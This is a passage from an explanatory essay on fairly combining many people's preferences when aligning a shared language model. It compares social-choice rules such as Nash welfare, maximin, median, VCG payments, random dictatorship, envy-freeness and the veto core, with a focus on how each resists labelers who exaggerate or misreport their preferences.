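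To keep people truthful, the mechanism may discard much of what it divides. If Ana and Ben want the same divisible good, the Nash rule gives each of them half. Ben would get twice as much without Ana, so she keeps only half of her share, and Ben likewise keeps half of his. The mechanism discards the remaining half of the good. It withholds nothing when no two people want the same good. In general, it guarantees everyone at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their value under the Nash rule. Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism for n people can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that value, which is 75% for two people and approaches 50% for large groups.

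Withholding part of one person's share is harder with a shared model. A developer could follow Ana on 25% of prompts and Ben on 25%, and give neutral answers to the rest. But if fifty other people want the same answers as Ana, withholding those answers from her also withholds them from the other fifty. Cole and colleagues' proof assumes that each person cares only about their own goods, but people who share a model all receive the same policy.

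### When everyone shares one outcome

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study this case in *Fair mixing*. Each person says which options they like, and a rule selects a mixture of options, such as a weekly schedule for a club. A person's utility is the share of the mixture made up of options they like. Since each option is worth either 1 or 0 to a person, people can lie only about which options they like, not about scale.

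In their simplest example, the first person likes options A and B, the second likes only B, and the third likes only C. If the first person pretends to like only A, all three rules give each option a third of the mixture.

| Rule | Honest mixture | First person's utility if honest | If lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | All B | 1 | 2/3 |
| Nash | 2/3 B, 1/3 C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 B, 1/2 C | 1/2 | 2/3 |

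The lie helps the liar only under the egalitarian rule, a refined version of maximin. The utilitarian rule gives the third person nothing, but it is strategyproof in this setting because it picks the options that the most people like. Its strategyproofness doesn't extend to numerical rewards, which people can exaggerate.

The Nash rule is vulnerable to misreporting in slightly larger groups. Suppose the first person likes A and B, the second likes B, the third likes C, and the fourth likes A and C. If everyone reports honestly, the mixture is half B and half C, and the first person gets an option they like 50% of the time. If the first person hides their liking for B, the mixture becomes 37.5% A, 25% B and 37.5% C, and they get an option they like 62.5% of the time. The second person's share falls from 50% to 25%. The first person gains by putting all their influence behind A and relying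 on the second person to support B.

Sometimes a developer can discourage such lies by excluding people from options they claim to dislike, as a club can turn away members who said they couldn't attend a meeting. Here exclusion would leave the liar with only the 37.5% from A, so honesty would be better. Aziz and colleagues prove that exclusion always removes the incentive to lie under the egalitarian rule, but not always under the Nash rule. In their 36-person counterexample, someone gains by claiming to like an extra option.

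In return, the Nash rule gives groups more protection. It gives opposing groups influence in proportion to their size, as in the earlier example of one person against a hundred. More generally, if everyone in a group likes the same option, the group's average utility is at least its share of the population, even if they disagree about everything else.

Aziz and colleagues also describe a strategyproof alternative, the conditional utilitarian rule. It gives each person an equal share of the mixture and assigns that share to the most widely supported option the person likes. Every group with identical preferences gets influence in proportion to its size. However, the result can be wasteful, meaning that another mixture could improve everyone's utility. With 27 people, the improvement is at most a factor of about 1.4, but with 1,000 people their guarantee allows a factor of up to 3.7. An earlier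 theorem shows that no strategyproof rule can avoid waste and also guarantee each of n people an option they like at least 1/n of the time.

### Ignoring real intensity and need

Protection against exaggerated scales has a serious drawback, because the Nash rule treats a real hundredfold difference in stakes the same way as a false one. The kidney patient has a hundred times as much at stake as each of the two users who care about tone. If the model cannot satisfy both the patient and those users, it gives the patient safe advice a third of the time under the Nash rule and every time under the utilitarian rule.

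Elokda and colleagues defend ignoring scale when there is no reason to give some people lasting priority. They consider access to a fast highway lane, where drivers would exaggerate their urgency if absolute urgency determined who got in. They acknowledge that for a single decision, the Nash rule disregards many differences and often amounts to a lottery. They therefore apply it to people's average rewards over many decisions, so that a driver who is rarely in a hurry gets priority on the few days when they are.

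The same approach helps with a language model. Suppose Ana has 9 units at stake on one prompt and 1 on another, and Ben's stakes are reversed. Applying the Nash rule to each prompt separately splits both prompts equally and gives each person 5 units. Applying it to their totals gives each person the prompt they care about more, which is worth 9 units to them. As with normalization across all prompts, this helps the kidney patient only if the other two users care more about something else than about tone. Someone whose stakes are high on every prompt still gets no more influence than someone whose stakes are always low.

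Developers can give such a person a higher fixed weight, as Elokda and colleagues suggest for emergency caregivers. But weights work poorly for the kidney patient. If the patient has weight w and two other users each have weight 1, the patient gets safe advice a fraction w/(w + 2) of the time. A weight of 38 raises this to 95%, and no finite weight raises it to 100%.

Sathvik and colleagues handle medical needs outside the welfare rule. Their system removes any food that breaks a member's dietary limits, such as 500 mg of sodium per serving for someone with high blood pressure, however much anyone would enjoy it. When they took the dietary rules out of both the prediction model and the filter, 14.4% of recommendations broke a limit. A developer could similarly require safe food advice for kidney patients and use the Nash rule only for the remaining choices. People could still lie about a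 diagnosis, but it is easier to check than the size of a reward.

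## Rules that reduce the gain from misreporting

A developer can look for a strategyproof training method, one under which nobody gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that current methods fail this test, sometimes badly.

Their example of a lie under maximin has two labelers and two answers. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each labeler. Answer B is worth 0.75 to one of them and 0.375 to the other. If both report honestly, A has the higher minimum and wins. If the labeler who prefers B claims that A is worth nothing to them, B wins. The liar gains 0.25 and the other labeler loses 0.125. A model that could mix the two answers would give B only 57% of the time, but the lie would still raise the liar's average reward from 0.5 to 0.64.

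A lie can do more damage when the developer maximizes the average. Suppose ten people each value A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B rhymes, but nobody cares about that. If the eleventh person claims to love rhymes and reports a reward of 10.1 for B, the developer chooses B and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that one liar can make the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic method almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data.

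### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most about 1/k of the best attainable average reward.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. If voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favorite. A training method that selects one answer to a prompt is also a voting rule, because people's rewards imply rankings. A strategyproof method therefore has only two possibilities:

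- It always follows one labeler. Suppose this labeler values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while everyone else values Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method picks X, for a total reward of about 1, when Y would give a total of about k.
- It only ever chooses between the same two answers. If everyone loves a third answer, they all get almost nothing.

Adding chance doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose 100 people have 100 different favorites, each worth 1 to one person and almost nothing to the rest. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing a random person's favorite gives an average reward of about 0.01. A lottery might sometimes select the shared second choice, but if there are enough possible answers, any lottery will almost never select at least one of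 them, and that one could be the shared second choice.

The theorem is about average reward, but this example extends it to low-p objectives. The compromise gives everyone 0.99, so its power mean is 0.99 at every p. When p is 1 or less, a power mean never exceeds the average, so the strategyproof method scores at most about 0.01.

A developer can escape this conclusion by limiting the kinds of preferences people can have, or by charging them money.

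### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the preferences. They assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its brevity and humor. They also assume that the model can set each feature to any level without affecting the others. Their method, the pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons.
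2. Around each estimate, construct a range of weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well.
3. For every combination of weights from these ranges, find the median weight on each feature across labelers.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable of these medians.

Suppose five labelers put weights of −3, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on brevity, which runs from −1 for the longest answers to 1 for the shortest. The average weight is −0.1, so a utilitarian rule chooses long answers. The labeler with a weight of 1 could reverse this by claiming a weight of 3, which would raise the average to 0.3. The median weight is 0.5, so the median rule chooses short answers, and the labeler with a weight of −3 could claim −300 without changing the result. Only the sign of the median matters, so in effect labelers take a majority vote on each feature.

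If the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty is always a best strategy. Estimation weakens this guarantee, because an error can move a labeler's estimated weight across zero, and exaggerating makes that less likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, a lie gains a labeler no more than a constant times

κ · √[(d + log(k/δ))/n].

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons from each. The factor κ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the answers that policies might give. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

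The chosen policy's average reward also falls short of the best possible by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The second term grows with the number of labelers, so if that number doubles, each labeler must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the term steady. The first term assumes that the median approaches the average as more labelers join, which isn't true in general. If 60% of people have a weight of 0.5 and 40% have a weight of −3, the median stays near 0.5 and the average near −0.9 however many people take part. The March 2025 version of the paper reports no experiments showing how much these assumptions matter for a real language model.

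The median rule doesn't preserve a low-p objective. In the brevity example, it gives the person at −3 a reward of −3, while maximin would choose answers of medium length and give everyone 0. A minority that disagrees with the majority about every feature has no influence. People may also lie when they have nothing to gain, as many did under the median-based rule in Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment.

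### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues instead use money to reduce the gain from misreporting. They find that a group can gain by underrating its least favorite answer even if the developer scales each group's rewards so that their total or maximum is 1. Suppose one group values three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, another values them at 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the starting model gives each answer equally often. If both groups are honest, all three answers have the same total reward, so training changes nothing and each group gets an average reward of 0.6. If the first group reports zero for its least favorite answer, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength 0.1, the trained model gives that answer only 6% of the time. The lying group's average reward rises to 0.76 and the other group's falls to 0.44.

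Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by charging each group for the loss it imposes on everyone else. Economists call this a VCG payment, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It would have stopped Ana in the earlier example, where she made A win by pretending that the compromise B was worth nothing to her. Without Ana, the developer would choose B, which is worth 1.7 to Ben and Cara together.

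| | Ana is honest, B wins | Ana lies, A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ben and Cara's value | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Ana's payment | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ana's value after payment | 0.6 | 0.1 |

After paying, Ana is left with her own value plus Ben's and Cara's, minus 1.7. She can't change the 1.7, and the utilitarian rule already maximizes the sum of the three values when she is honest, so she can't gain by misreporting.

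People who report honestly sometimes have to pay too. Ben owes 0.2 because including him changes the winner from A to B, which lowers Ana and Cara's combined reward from 1.8 to 1.6.

When Sun and colleagues added these charges to their Llama-2 experiments, honest reporting gave the best result after payment for all three pairs of group sizes (3 and 7, 5 and 5, 7 and 3). They tested only two kinds of lie and chose among a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new model for each report. Their proofs also cover other lies. If errors in the recorded rewards never exceed ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting.

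Calculating the charges takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out, to find out what the others would have received. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early. Honesty would remain optimal, but the developer may end up owing some groups money. The developer could instead reuse versions of the model saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee.

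*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* also proposes charging labelers. Each labeler reports a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one, and with a suitable charge, labelers do best by reporting their true probabilities. The paper assumes that labelers want the combined probabilities to be close to their own, which differs from wanting a model that serves them well. The result therefore doesn't show that a low-p average of people's rewards would be safe from misreporting.

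### Who would pay

Sun and colleagues consider a company that trains one model for several customers, such as hospitals with different specialties in the same city. These customers already share the cost of training, so the developer could adjust each one's bill. Charging hired annotators makes less sense, since most have little at stake in how the model behaves. Charging the general public for giving feedback would probably drive many people away.

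The method also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone. A poor person may need a change badly and still be unable to pay much for it, so a rule that measures rewards in money will underrate that need. Because the charge falls on whoever changes the outcome, a Yoruba speaker might have to pay for pulling the model away from what English speakers prefer. The developer can give money back, but only in amounts that don't depend on the recipient's own report, since otherwise the refund would create a new reason to lie.

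### Why payments cannot support a negative p

The VCG payment works because the utilitarian objective is a sum. Sun and colleagues point out that the payment doesn't extend to Nash social welfare or maximin. For Nash welfare, the partial allocation mechanism has a similar effect by withholding part of each person's share. When p is negative, no system of payments can make honest reporting optimal if people's scales are private and reflect what they would pay for each prompt.

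Suppose Ana and Ben are in total conflict, the developer uses maximin, and Ben reports a scale of 1. Ana gets half the prompts if she reports a scale of 1, and a fifth if she reports a scale of 4. Let c be the extra charge for reporting 1 instead of 4.

- If her true scale is 4, honesty gives her a reward of 0.8 and lying gives her 2. To keep her honest, c must be at least 1.2.
- If her true scale is 1, honesty gives her 0.5 and lying gives her 0.2. To keep her honest, c can be at most 0.3.

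No charge meets both conditions. The same conflict arises at every negative p, because the rule gives Ana fewer prompts when each prompt is worth more to her. Payments can make people honest only if a larger scale never reduces their share. Rules with p of zero or more meet this requirement in the Ana and Ben example.

### Voting on each prompt

A developer can also make exaggeration useless by ignoring the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses between two candidate answers to each prompt in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They summarize a model by its impact, meaning how much more its choices favor each feature than random choices would.

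A person's welfare is the sum of these impacts, each multiplied by the person's weight on that feature. For any mixture of two models' impacts, some third model produces that mixture or comes arbitrarily close to it. Training then amounts to choosing a point in a convex "impact space", where results from voting theory apply.

In one family of rules, people vote for one of two answers to each prompt, and gaining a vote never makes an answer less likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all these rules are strategyproof, because a false vote can't improve the outcome for the voter on that prompt and doesn't affect other prompts. Exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't change the vote. The argument depends on having only two answers per prompt, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies once three can win.

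The family includes majority voting and random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen person on each prompt. If 70% of people prefer an answer, random dictatorship gives it 70% of the time. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because one model with suitable probabilities can give everyone the same expected welfare, or come arbitrarily close.

Pooled RLHF resembles this rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the model faces the same mix of prompts in training and in use, each person's expected welfare is the same as under a process that copies a randomly chosen labeler's choice on each prompt. That process would be strategyproof if labelers always chose the answer they preferred, but labelers like Dev can gain influence by choosing more consistently. The earlier example of lying under the Borda count also depended on having three possible answers and a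 model that always gave the winning one.

### The cost on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much random dictatorship reduces average welfare, using people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two language-model responses is better. They fitted weights to each person's choices and compared the rule with the policy that maximizes average welfare. Choosing at random scores zero. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who prefer each answer, so a 70–30 split has a margin of 0.4.

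| Subject | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss grows as people disagree more. On a single question that splits people 70–30, where everyone cares equally, random dictatorship loses 60% of the possible gain over a coin flip. Majority voting would lose nothing, but the minority would never get its way.

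These percentages depend on how the researchers measured intensity. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so part of the measured loss may come from removing influence that people like Carla get from choosing consistently. The food data also came from only 19 people, compared with 2,387 for the language-model data.

The worst-case loss has no limit. Under random dictatorship, as under the Nash rule, the kidney patient gets safe advice only a third of the time when the other two users care about tone. This produces less total welfare than a coin flip would. Under majority voting, the patient would never get safe advice.

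### Rewarding accuracy

When a question has a correct answer, the developer can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan designed a method for feedback that arrives repeatedly, such as drivers' reports on whether a route is congested. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform later checks what happened. It then multiplies the worker's weight by

1 − α × (squared error),

where α sets how strongly errors count. Workers who want as much weight as possible do best to report what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.40 if they report 100%. Over T rounds, the platform's total loss exceeds that of the most accurate worker by at most an amount proportional to √T, so the average excess approaches zero. Taking the median report doesn't guarantee this, because the median never learns which worker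 to trust.

The method doesn't suit disagreements about taste, since no later observation can show that Ana was wrong to dislike an answer. If the developer treated the majority's view as correct, people with unusual tastes would steadily lose influence, which is the opposite of what a low p is meant to do.

### Protecting the worst-off without rewarding lies

None of these papers offers a strategyproof method for maximin or any negative p. Another result of Wojtowicz and colleagues helps explain why. They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favorite outcome from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. When Ana and Ben are in total conflict, Ana's favorite is the outcome that gives her the most prompts, whatever her scale, so under a strategyproof rule her share can't depend on the scale she reports. Among power means, only p = 0 makes her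 share independent of that scale.

Exclusion makes the egalitarian rule for clubs strategyproof, but the rule avoids this problem only because people in that setting have no scale to misreport. Excluding people from some of a shared model's answers would also be difficult.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a method that maximizes average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a chosen minimum, which can be as high as the maximin level. In effect, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They don't claim this version is strategyproof, and people can exploit it by hiding what they already like.

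Suppose the floor requires that nobody be worse off than if coin flips chose between responses X and Y. On two equally common prompts, 99 people prefer X to Y by 1. Ana prefers X by 3 on one prompt and Y by 1 on the other. If the model gives X on both, Ana's total gain over coin flips is 1, so the floor has no effect. If she pretends not to care about the prompt where she prefers X, the developer must flip a coin on the other one to satisfy the floor. Ana's true gain then rises from 1 to 1.5, and everyone else's falls from 1 to 0.5.

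A strategyproof rule can meet this particular floor. The developer could use an answer if everyone votes for it, and flip a coin otherwise. Nobody would do worse than under coin flips, and no false vote would help. But in a large group, coin flips would decide most prompts. If each person independently dissents on 1% of prompts, 100 people would all vote for the usual favorite on only 37% of prompts, and 1,000 people on 0.004%.

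Fixed weights are more practical. Random dictatorship remains strategyproof with any weights the developer chooses before people report. If tests show that a model makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English, the developer could double the weight of Yoruba speakers. These speakers would gain nothing by underrating the model's answers, because their ratings wouldn't affect the weights. Other people would have a reason to pose as Yoruba speakers, but a developer can check someone's language more easily than their satisfaction.

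## Equal resources, envy-freeness and equal shares of influence

A developer who fixes people's weights before they report judges fairness by what people receive, not by how satisfied they are with it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this view in 1981 under the name "equality of resources". Ben gets the same share whether he is easy or hard to please, so he gains nothing by seeming dissatisfied.

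### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin imagined castaways dividing up a desert island. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains, he thought a fair division was one in which nobody prefers anyone else's allocation to their own. He called this the envy test, although it concerns preferences and not the emotion. To pass it, the castaways hold an auction in which everyone has the same budget. Nobody ends up preferring another person's bundle, because anyone could have bought it.

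Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have 100 tokens each, and the island has 50 loaves of bread and 20 bottles of wine. Ana wants only bread, and the other two want only wine. Bread sells for 2 tokens a loaf and wine for 10 a bottle, so Ana gets all the bread, and Ben and Cara get 10 bottles each. Now suppose Ben needs twice as much wine as Cara to be equally satisfied. Equalizing their satisfaction would give him about 13 bottles. In the auction he still gets 10, and he would not swap them for what Ana or Cara has.

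Nobody gets extra tokens for being hard to satisfy. The price of wine depends on who else wants it, so if Cara switched to bread, Ben could buy all 20 bottles with his 100 tokens. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* describes this as the main idea of the theory, that the value of someone's share should reflect how much other people lose by being denied it.

Ben gains nothing by pretending to be miserable, but he may still get a better bundle by bidding dishonestly about what he wants, as in the Fisher market described earlier. With linear preferences, this can at most double his true utility.

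### The economists' definition

Varian (1985), in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources*, pointed out that economists had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas. Duncan Foley had defined an envy-free allocation in 1967, and Hal Varian had developed the concept in 1974. If Aᵢ is person i's bundle, an allocation is envy-free when

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j.

The same person's utility appears on both sides of the comparison, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the result. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people do not have to agree on a common measure of utility.

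That advantage disappears once someone measures how large the envy is. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines the amount by which i envies j as the larger of uᵢ(Aⱼ) − uᵢ(Aᵢ) and zero, and lists ways to combine these amounts across people. If a developer minimizes the sum of these amounts, Ana can make her envy count ten times as much by multiplying her utilities by ten.

### Testing for envy between users

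Developers can apply the envy test directly when a system gives different people different things. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) brought the test to machine learning. In one of its examples, a company decides which credit card to offer each customer. Bob's card may have a higher annual fee than Alice's, but this is fair under the test if Bob prefers his own card, perhaps because its rewards suit him better. The company could prevent all envy by offering everyone their favorite card, so the test constrains it only when its interests differ from its customers'.

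A system that causes no envy among the people in its training data may still cause envy among new customers. Balcan and colleagues prove that, without limits on the kind of rule the system can learn, the data needed to prevent this can grow exponentially with the number of traits that describe each person. They construct a case with ten traits in which data on about 524,000 people is not enough. In at least one in 25 random pairs, the first person would still envy the second by a noticeable margin. If the rule comes from a simple enough family, the data needed grows only about in proportion to the family's complexity.

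Envy-freeness works badly as a test when there is one good outcome and one bad one. If everyone wants a loan, avoiding envy means giving everyone the same chance of getting one, however likely they are to repay it. Balcan and colleagues reject that result as unreasonable.

Checking for envy also requires knowing what people would think of things they did not receive. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) proposes an experiment in which an auditor sometimes gives a user the recommendations meant for another user and observes whether the user does better with them. The auditor also has to check that this doesn't reveal the other user's private information.

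*Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies envy that arises because a system is still learning. Users have identical tastes and arrive one after another. Suppose the quality of two restaurants varies randomly between 0 and 1 each day. The system sends the day's first user to restaurant 1. If the quality there is at least 0.5, it sends the second user there too, and otherwise it tries restaurant 2. The first user gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 0.625, because the second benefits from what the system learned from the first.

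If the same person always arrived first, the expected gap would reach 12.5 after 100 days. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that when the order of arrival is random, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. If the system can influence the order, the gap stays below a fixed limit, however many days pass. They define envy as the difference between two users' total rewards, which makes sense when users have identical tastes. For Ana and Ben, this definition would again require comparing their scales.

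### Dividing computing time

Computing time is easier to divide, because a developer can measure it without asking about anyone's preferences. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that share processors during long tasks. Each task's score is the processing it was entitled to under equal sharing, divided by the processing it completed. Suppose two tasks share one processor, and one takes 40 minutes when it would take 10 alone. Its equal share was 20 minutes of processing and it completed 10 minutes' worth, so its score is 2.

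Lee and colleagues built a system that gives priority to tasks with high scores. Compared with existing systems, it reduced the 99th-percentile score, which only the worst-treated 1% of tasks exceed, by an average of 44%, while completing 92–127% as much work. Users gain nothing by complaining, and starting extra agents within one task does not increase the task's share. However, users can increase their share by splitting their work into several tasks, just as people can by claiming to be several people under most power means.

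An equal split wastes time on people who don't currently need it, but giving priority to urgent work brings back the incentive to lie. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) warns that users will exaggerate if their priority depends on urgency they declare themselves. Elokda and colleagues propose a solution close to Dworkin's auction. In their highway example, each driver has a budget of tokens that cannot be sold and bids some of them for the fast lane each day. Those who get in pay tokens, which the system redistributes among all the drivers. Someone who exaggerates today's urgency then has fewer tokens for a day when they are in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this produces the highest long-run Nash welfare.

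### Why the test is empty for a shared model

*Honor Among Bandits* (2024) observes that two players with equal allocations never envy each other. People who share a model all have the same policy π, so the envy test compares uᵢ(π) with itself. Every policy therefore passes, including one that follows Ana on every prompt and never follows Ben.

Comparing the answers people get does not solve the problem. An English speaker may get much better answers than a Yoruba speaker, but a Yoruba speaker who doesn't read English has no use for those answers and so doesn't envy them.

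The test becomes somewhat useful again if a developer trains separate models for different communities, since people can then prefer another community's model. *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (2015) studies a similar problem, in which each family shares one piece of cake but its members have different tastes. It proves that a cake can be divided into k connected pieces, one for each of k families, so that at least 1/k of each family's members feel no envy, which is only a fifth when there are five families.

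A developer can divide influence over the shared model equally among stakeholders. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains when equal influence matters. If annotators only supply evidence, such as which answers are harmful, the developer needs a wide range of people but not proportional numbers from each group. But if annotators have authority over how the model should behave, they resemble a small legislature, and their representation is a question of fairness in itself.

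### Ranking policies by volume

Random dictatorship with equal weights is one way to share influence equally, but it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favorite. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops rules that can choose such compromises. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every policy a point in space. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides.

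A policy's rank for Ana is the fraction of this shape's volume made up of policies she likes no better. This equals the chance that she likes it at least as much as a policy picked at random. With a single prompt and two answers, the shape is a line. If Ana prefers the first answer and Ben the second, a policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time has a rank of 70% for her and 30% for him.

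Suppose Ana's reward changes from R to aR + b, where a is positive. She still ranks policies in the same order, so all volumes and ranks stay the same. Rules that use only ranks therefore give the same result whatever a and b are, which no power mean does. Under these rules, Carla also gets no advantage over Dev by choosing more consistently.

Alamdari and colleagues use these ranks to adapt two standards of fairness:

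- **Proportional veto core.** Hervé Moulin proposed this standard in 1981 for choices from a finite list. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of other policies, and that set has at least 1 − s of the total volume, plus a small margin ε. The core contains every policy that no group can block. For example, 60% of people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it (ignoring ε).
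- **Quantile fairness.** A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for everyone.

To find a policy in the veto core, the developer has each person in turn remove about 1/n of the total volume, starting with the remaining policies they like least. The developer then chooses from what is left.

For quantile fairness, Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The center of gravity of the shape achieves this, but it does not depend on what anyone wants. They therefore search for the highest q that any policy can achieve for everyone. For each q they test, they calculate how much reward each person needs to reach it and check whether one policy can give everyone that much.

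This max-quantile rule is maximin applied to ranks instead of rewards. It removes the advantage of having a low ceiling, because everyone's ranks go up to 100%. When Ana's ceiling was 1 and Ben's was 0.4, maximin gave Ben 71% of the prompts, whereas max-quantile gives each of them half.

Many policies may satisfy either standard. To choose among these policies, Alamdari and colleagues suggest scaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, then maximizing the total. The result can therefore still depend on the choice of a common scale, which using ranks was meant to avoid.

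### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. A neglected warehouse may become risky and then have an incident. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor. With ten stakeholders, the largest possible factor was 40 times the smallest.

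The scores use rewards scaled from 0 to 1 for each person. The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone does equally well. A higher geometric mean is better. The Borda rule here maximizes the sum of everyone's ranks.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
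| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both settings. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the unscaled rewards. Scaling the rewards before applying those rules might have removed much of the gap. The experiment also left out the veto core and the Nash rule, which is unaffected by the random factors when rewards have a suitable zero.

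The simulation had 243 situations and six actions, and the researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies. They say that scaling beyond thousands of people, situations and actions will require better algorithms. A language model has far more possible prompts and responses.

### Influence depends on how policies are counted

Suppose one person wants the opposite of what a hundred others want. On a single prompt with two answers, the veto core gives the dissenter 1% of the influence, the same as the Nash rule. Max-quantile gives the dissenter 50%, as maximin does when everyone's rewards are on the same scale. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules between the proportional veto core and a version that gives majorities more power, so a developer who uses ranks still has to decide how strongly to protect minorities.

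The dissenter's influence under the veto core also depends on how many prompts the developer includes. If the prompts are equally common and everyone cares equally about all of them, the shares are:

| Prompts | Share that follows the dissenter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 43% |

With many prompts, almost every random policy follows the dissenter about half the time. Policies that follow them on less than 43% of 100 prompts take up only about 1% of the volume, so one person's veto can remove them all. The rule therefore comes close to maximin, although it appears to give everyone an equal share of influence. The developer could apply the rule to each prompt separately, which would keep the dissenter's share at 1%, but people could then no longer trade influence on prompts they care little about for more influence on other prompts.

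*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) measures a set of statements by how often a language model writes them, instead of by volume. A group of 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer a set of statements that the model writes more than 70% of the time (again ignoring ε). Suppose the model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. The minority can block the insults even if it is only 2% of the population. Under the Habermas Machine's voting rule, an insult could win if a slight majority preferred it.

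A developer can check for such blocks with a limited sample. Chooi and colleagues' method needs roughly 1/ε² statements and a similar number of questions about which statement a person likes least, so halving ε roughly quadruples both numbers. In tests with people simulated by ChatGPT, the method found statements that no group could block even with a small ε, while standard voting rules sometimes chose statements that large groups could block.

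But whoever sets up the model that writes the statements also decides how well each group's veto protects it. If three-quarters of the drafts suit the 30% group, it can block every draft it dislikes. If only a fifth suit the group, it can block the 30% of drafts it likes least, which leaves half of all drafts that it dislikes but cannot block. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the people involved.

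### Need, intensity and false rankings

Equal shares can leave people with very unequal results. Suppose every user gets an hour of computing time a day, and a blind user needs three times as long per task because the model has to describe images. The blind user finishes a third as many tasks, yet nobody envies anyone's hour. Dworkin proposed compensating disabled people according to how much insurance people would buy against disabilities if they didn't know who had them. The scheme would cover blindness but not a craving for plovers' eggs, a distinction that depends on what people are responsible for. But nobody actually agreed to the terms of this hypothetical insurance, and the payments might not cover what a disabled person needs.

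Evidence also suggests that people judge fairness partly by satisfaction. "Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models" cites experiments in which equality of payoffs was often a better predictor than envy-freeness of whether participants considered a division fair. Many users may therefore consider a model unfair if its developer equalizes only resources or influence.

Ranks also leave out how much is at stake for one person compared with another, so someone with almost no preference, like Gus, has as much influence as someone who cares deeply. If the kidney patient faces two users who care only about tone, the veto core gives safe advice a third of the time and max-quantile gives it half the time, whether a mistake would cause mild discomfort or death.

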